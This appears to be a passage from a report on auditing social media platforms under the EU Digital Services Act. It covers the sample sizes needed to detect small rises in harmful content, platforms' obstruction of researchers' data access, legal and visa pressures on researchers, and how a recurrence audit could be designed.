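Counts of public posts are the weakest evidence on reach, for the reasons Stray gives in his review of hate speech on X, but researchers can often go back and collect posts made before an unexpected change. Adding likes and shares is of limited help. Rogers notes the objection that such data don't show whether users sought out a post or the platform promoted it, a distinction researchers need to make when studying rebounds.

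### Why a small rise takes 1.2 million views to detect

Suppose an auditor wants to test for a rise in prevalence from 0.07% to 0.08%, roughly the change that Meta reported for bullying and harassment in early 2025. The auditor draws a random sample of views from before the change and another from after it, has people label every view, and compares the two. The usual formula for the number of views in each sample is

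n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prevalences, 0.0007 and 0.0008. z₁ is 1.96, which sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is

n = 7.85 × 0.0014989 / 0.0001² ≈ 1,180,000

or about 1.2 million views in each period.

The number is so large because harmful views are rare. In 1.2 million views in each period, the auditor should expect about 840 harmful ones before the change and 960 after it. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the two counts by about 42, so a difference of 120 is convincing but not overwhelming evidence of a rise. Larger rises are much easier to detect, and detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% would take about 34,000 views per period.

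Labelling mistakes matter more when harmful views are this rare. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless view in 1,000, they will produce about 1,200 false alarms, more than the 840 views that really are harmful. Retraining the reviewers between the two periods could create a false rise or hide a real one, which is the problem with Meta's figures for violent content in late 2025. The auditor can avoid this by mixing the two samples and having the same people label both, without telling them which period a view came from.

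A platform can easily draw a random sample of views because it records every view. At ten seconds per view, labelling the sample for one period would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two people working for a year. Meta could easily pay for that, but it would be a large expense for a university. The Commission can order a platform to hand over data, and the Act entitles auditors to the data they need. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. Their other route covers only public data, and a random sample of public posts is not a random sample of views, because most posts get very few views.

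Volunteers could supply the views instead, but the auditor would need more views in total. If each volunteer sees 250 posts a day, 160 people produce 1.2 million views in 30 days. But one person's views resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of views from different people. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of views per person and ρ measures the resemblance. With m = 7,500 and a ρ of only 0.001, the factor is about 8.5, so the auditor would need some 1,360 volunteers and over 10 million labelled views. Following the same people through both periods would recover some of the lost precision.

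Limiting the test to certain subjects, as SIMODS did, greatly reduces the number of views needed. Detecting a rise from 13% to 15% then takes about 4,700 independent views per period. But the result covers only the subjects the researchers thought to search for.

### How hard it is to get the data

In December 2024 the SIMODS researchers used the Act to ask each of the six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. LinkedIn provided one. TikTok granted access on 31 March 2025, too late for the first survey. Meta and YouTube didn't reply, even to reminders. X refused in January and by September hadn't answered the researchers' appeal. Rogers reports that the contributors to his book couldn't use the Act's new access rules and used scraping, marketing tools and invented profiles instead.

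Obstructing researchers accounted for €40 million of X's fine. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists failures including an overly narrow view of who qualifies as a researcher, poor handling of applications, and tight limits on how much data people could collect and for how long. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its violations, even though the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, with an independent audit, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the Commission or the board was right about the plan.

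Collecting data without permission carries legal risks. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, alleging that it had scraped posts illegally. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed a year later.

Researchers have also faced pressure from the US government. In 2025, the State Department announced that it would deny visas to people involved in what it called censorship. A cable that December told consular officers to "thoroughly explore" applicants' careers for work in fact-checking, content moderation or combating misinformation, and to try to find those applicants ineligible. *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the cable from a court ruling. The government also sanctioned five people under the policy, and its public reasons included a petition for researchers'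 access to platform data. The lawyers who challenged the policy denied that the five were working for foreign governments, PolitiFact reports.

On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) explains that the policy had also exposed noncitizens in the United States to detention and deportation. One researcher had stopped travelling abroad for fear of not being let back in, and a British academic said she had censored her own writing. The block lasts only while the lawsuit continues, and the court declined to review individual visa refusals. A researcher who may lose a visa has good reason to avoid a project that needs a year of follow-up.

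### What an audit for recurrence would need

A dated log of every change to ranking and moderation, including tests, partial rollbacks and failures, is the most useful record a platform could keep. Researchers had no such log for Facebook's emergency measures, and unrecorded changes to the feed complicated a published experiment. Meta objects that such details would help people evade the controls, which is a reasonable argument against publishing the log immediately but not against giving it to an auditor in confidence.

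The audit also needs a baseline from before the change, measured using the old definition of harm. The baseline would best cover a year, since some rumours are seasonal and many popular posts return even without a change in controls. The platform should keep confidential copies of what it deleted in that year. Otherwise the earlier period will seem to have had less harmful content than it did, as may have happened with the comments on lawmakers' posts.

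The auditor needs a comparison group that still has the control, and lifting the control in stages creates one. If a company lifts a control everywhere on the same day, regulators could reasonably ask why it didn't leave a few regions for later.

Before the change, the auditor should list the sources and files that the control is holding back, then track their reach along with that of new copies, replacement accounts and the same groups on other sites. A fixed list, however, misses new sources. On YouTube, the ten channels that had supplied many of the conspiracy recommendations almost disappeared from them after April 2019, but five others took their place. An auditor who followed only the first ten would have reported a nearly complete success. Random samples of all views, labelled afresh each time, would include the new channels.

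The same case shows how long the follow-up should last. Conspiracy recommendations on YouTube were lowest about four months after the company announced its policy, then rose for the next nine months. An audit published that summer would have recorded the fall but missed most of the rise. Checks after one month, six months and a year would fit the Act's yearly cycle, and the last check should also cover controls the company says it never changed.
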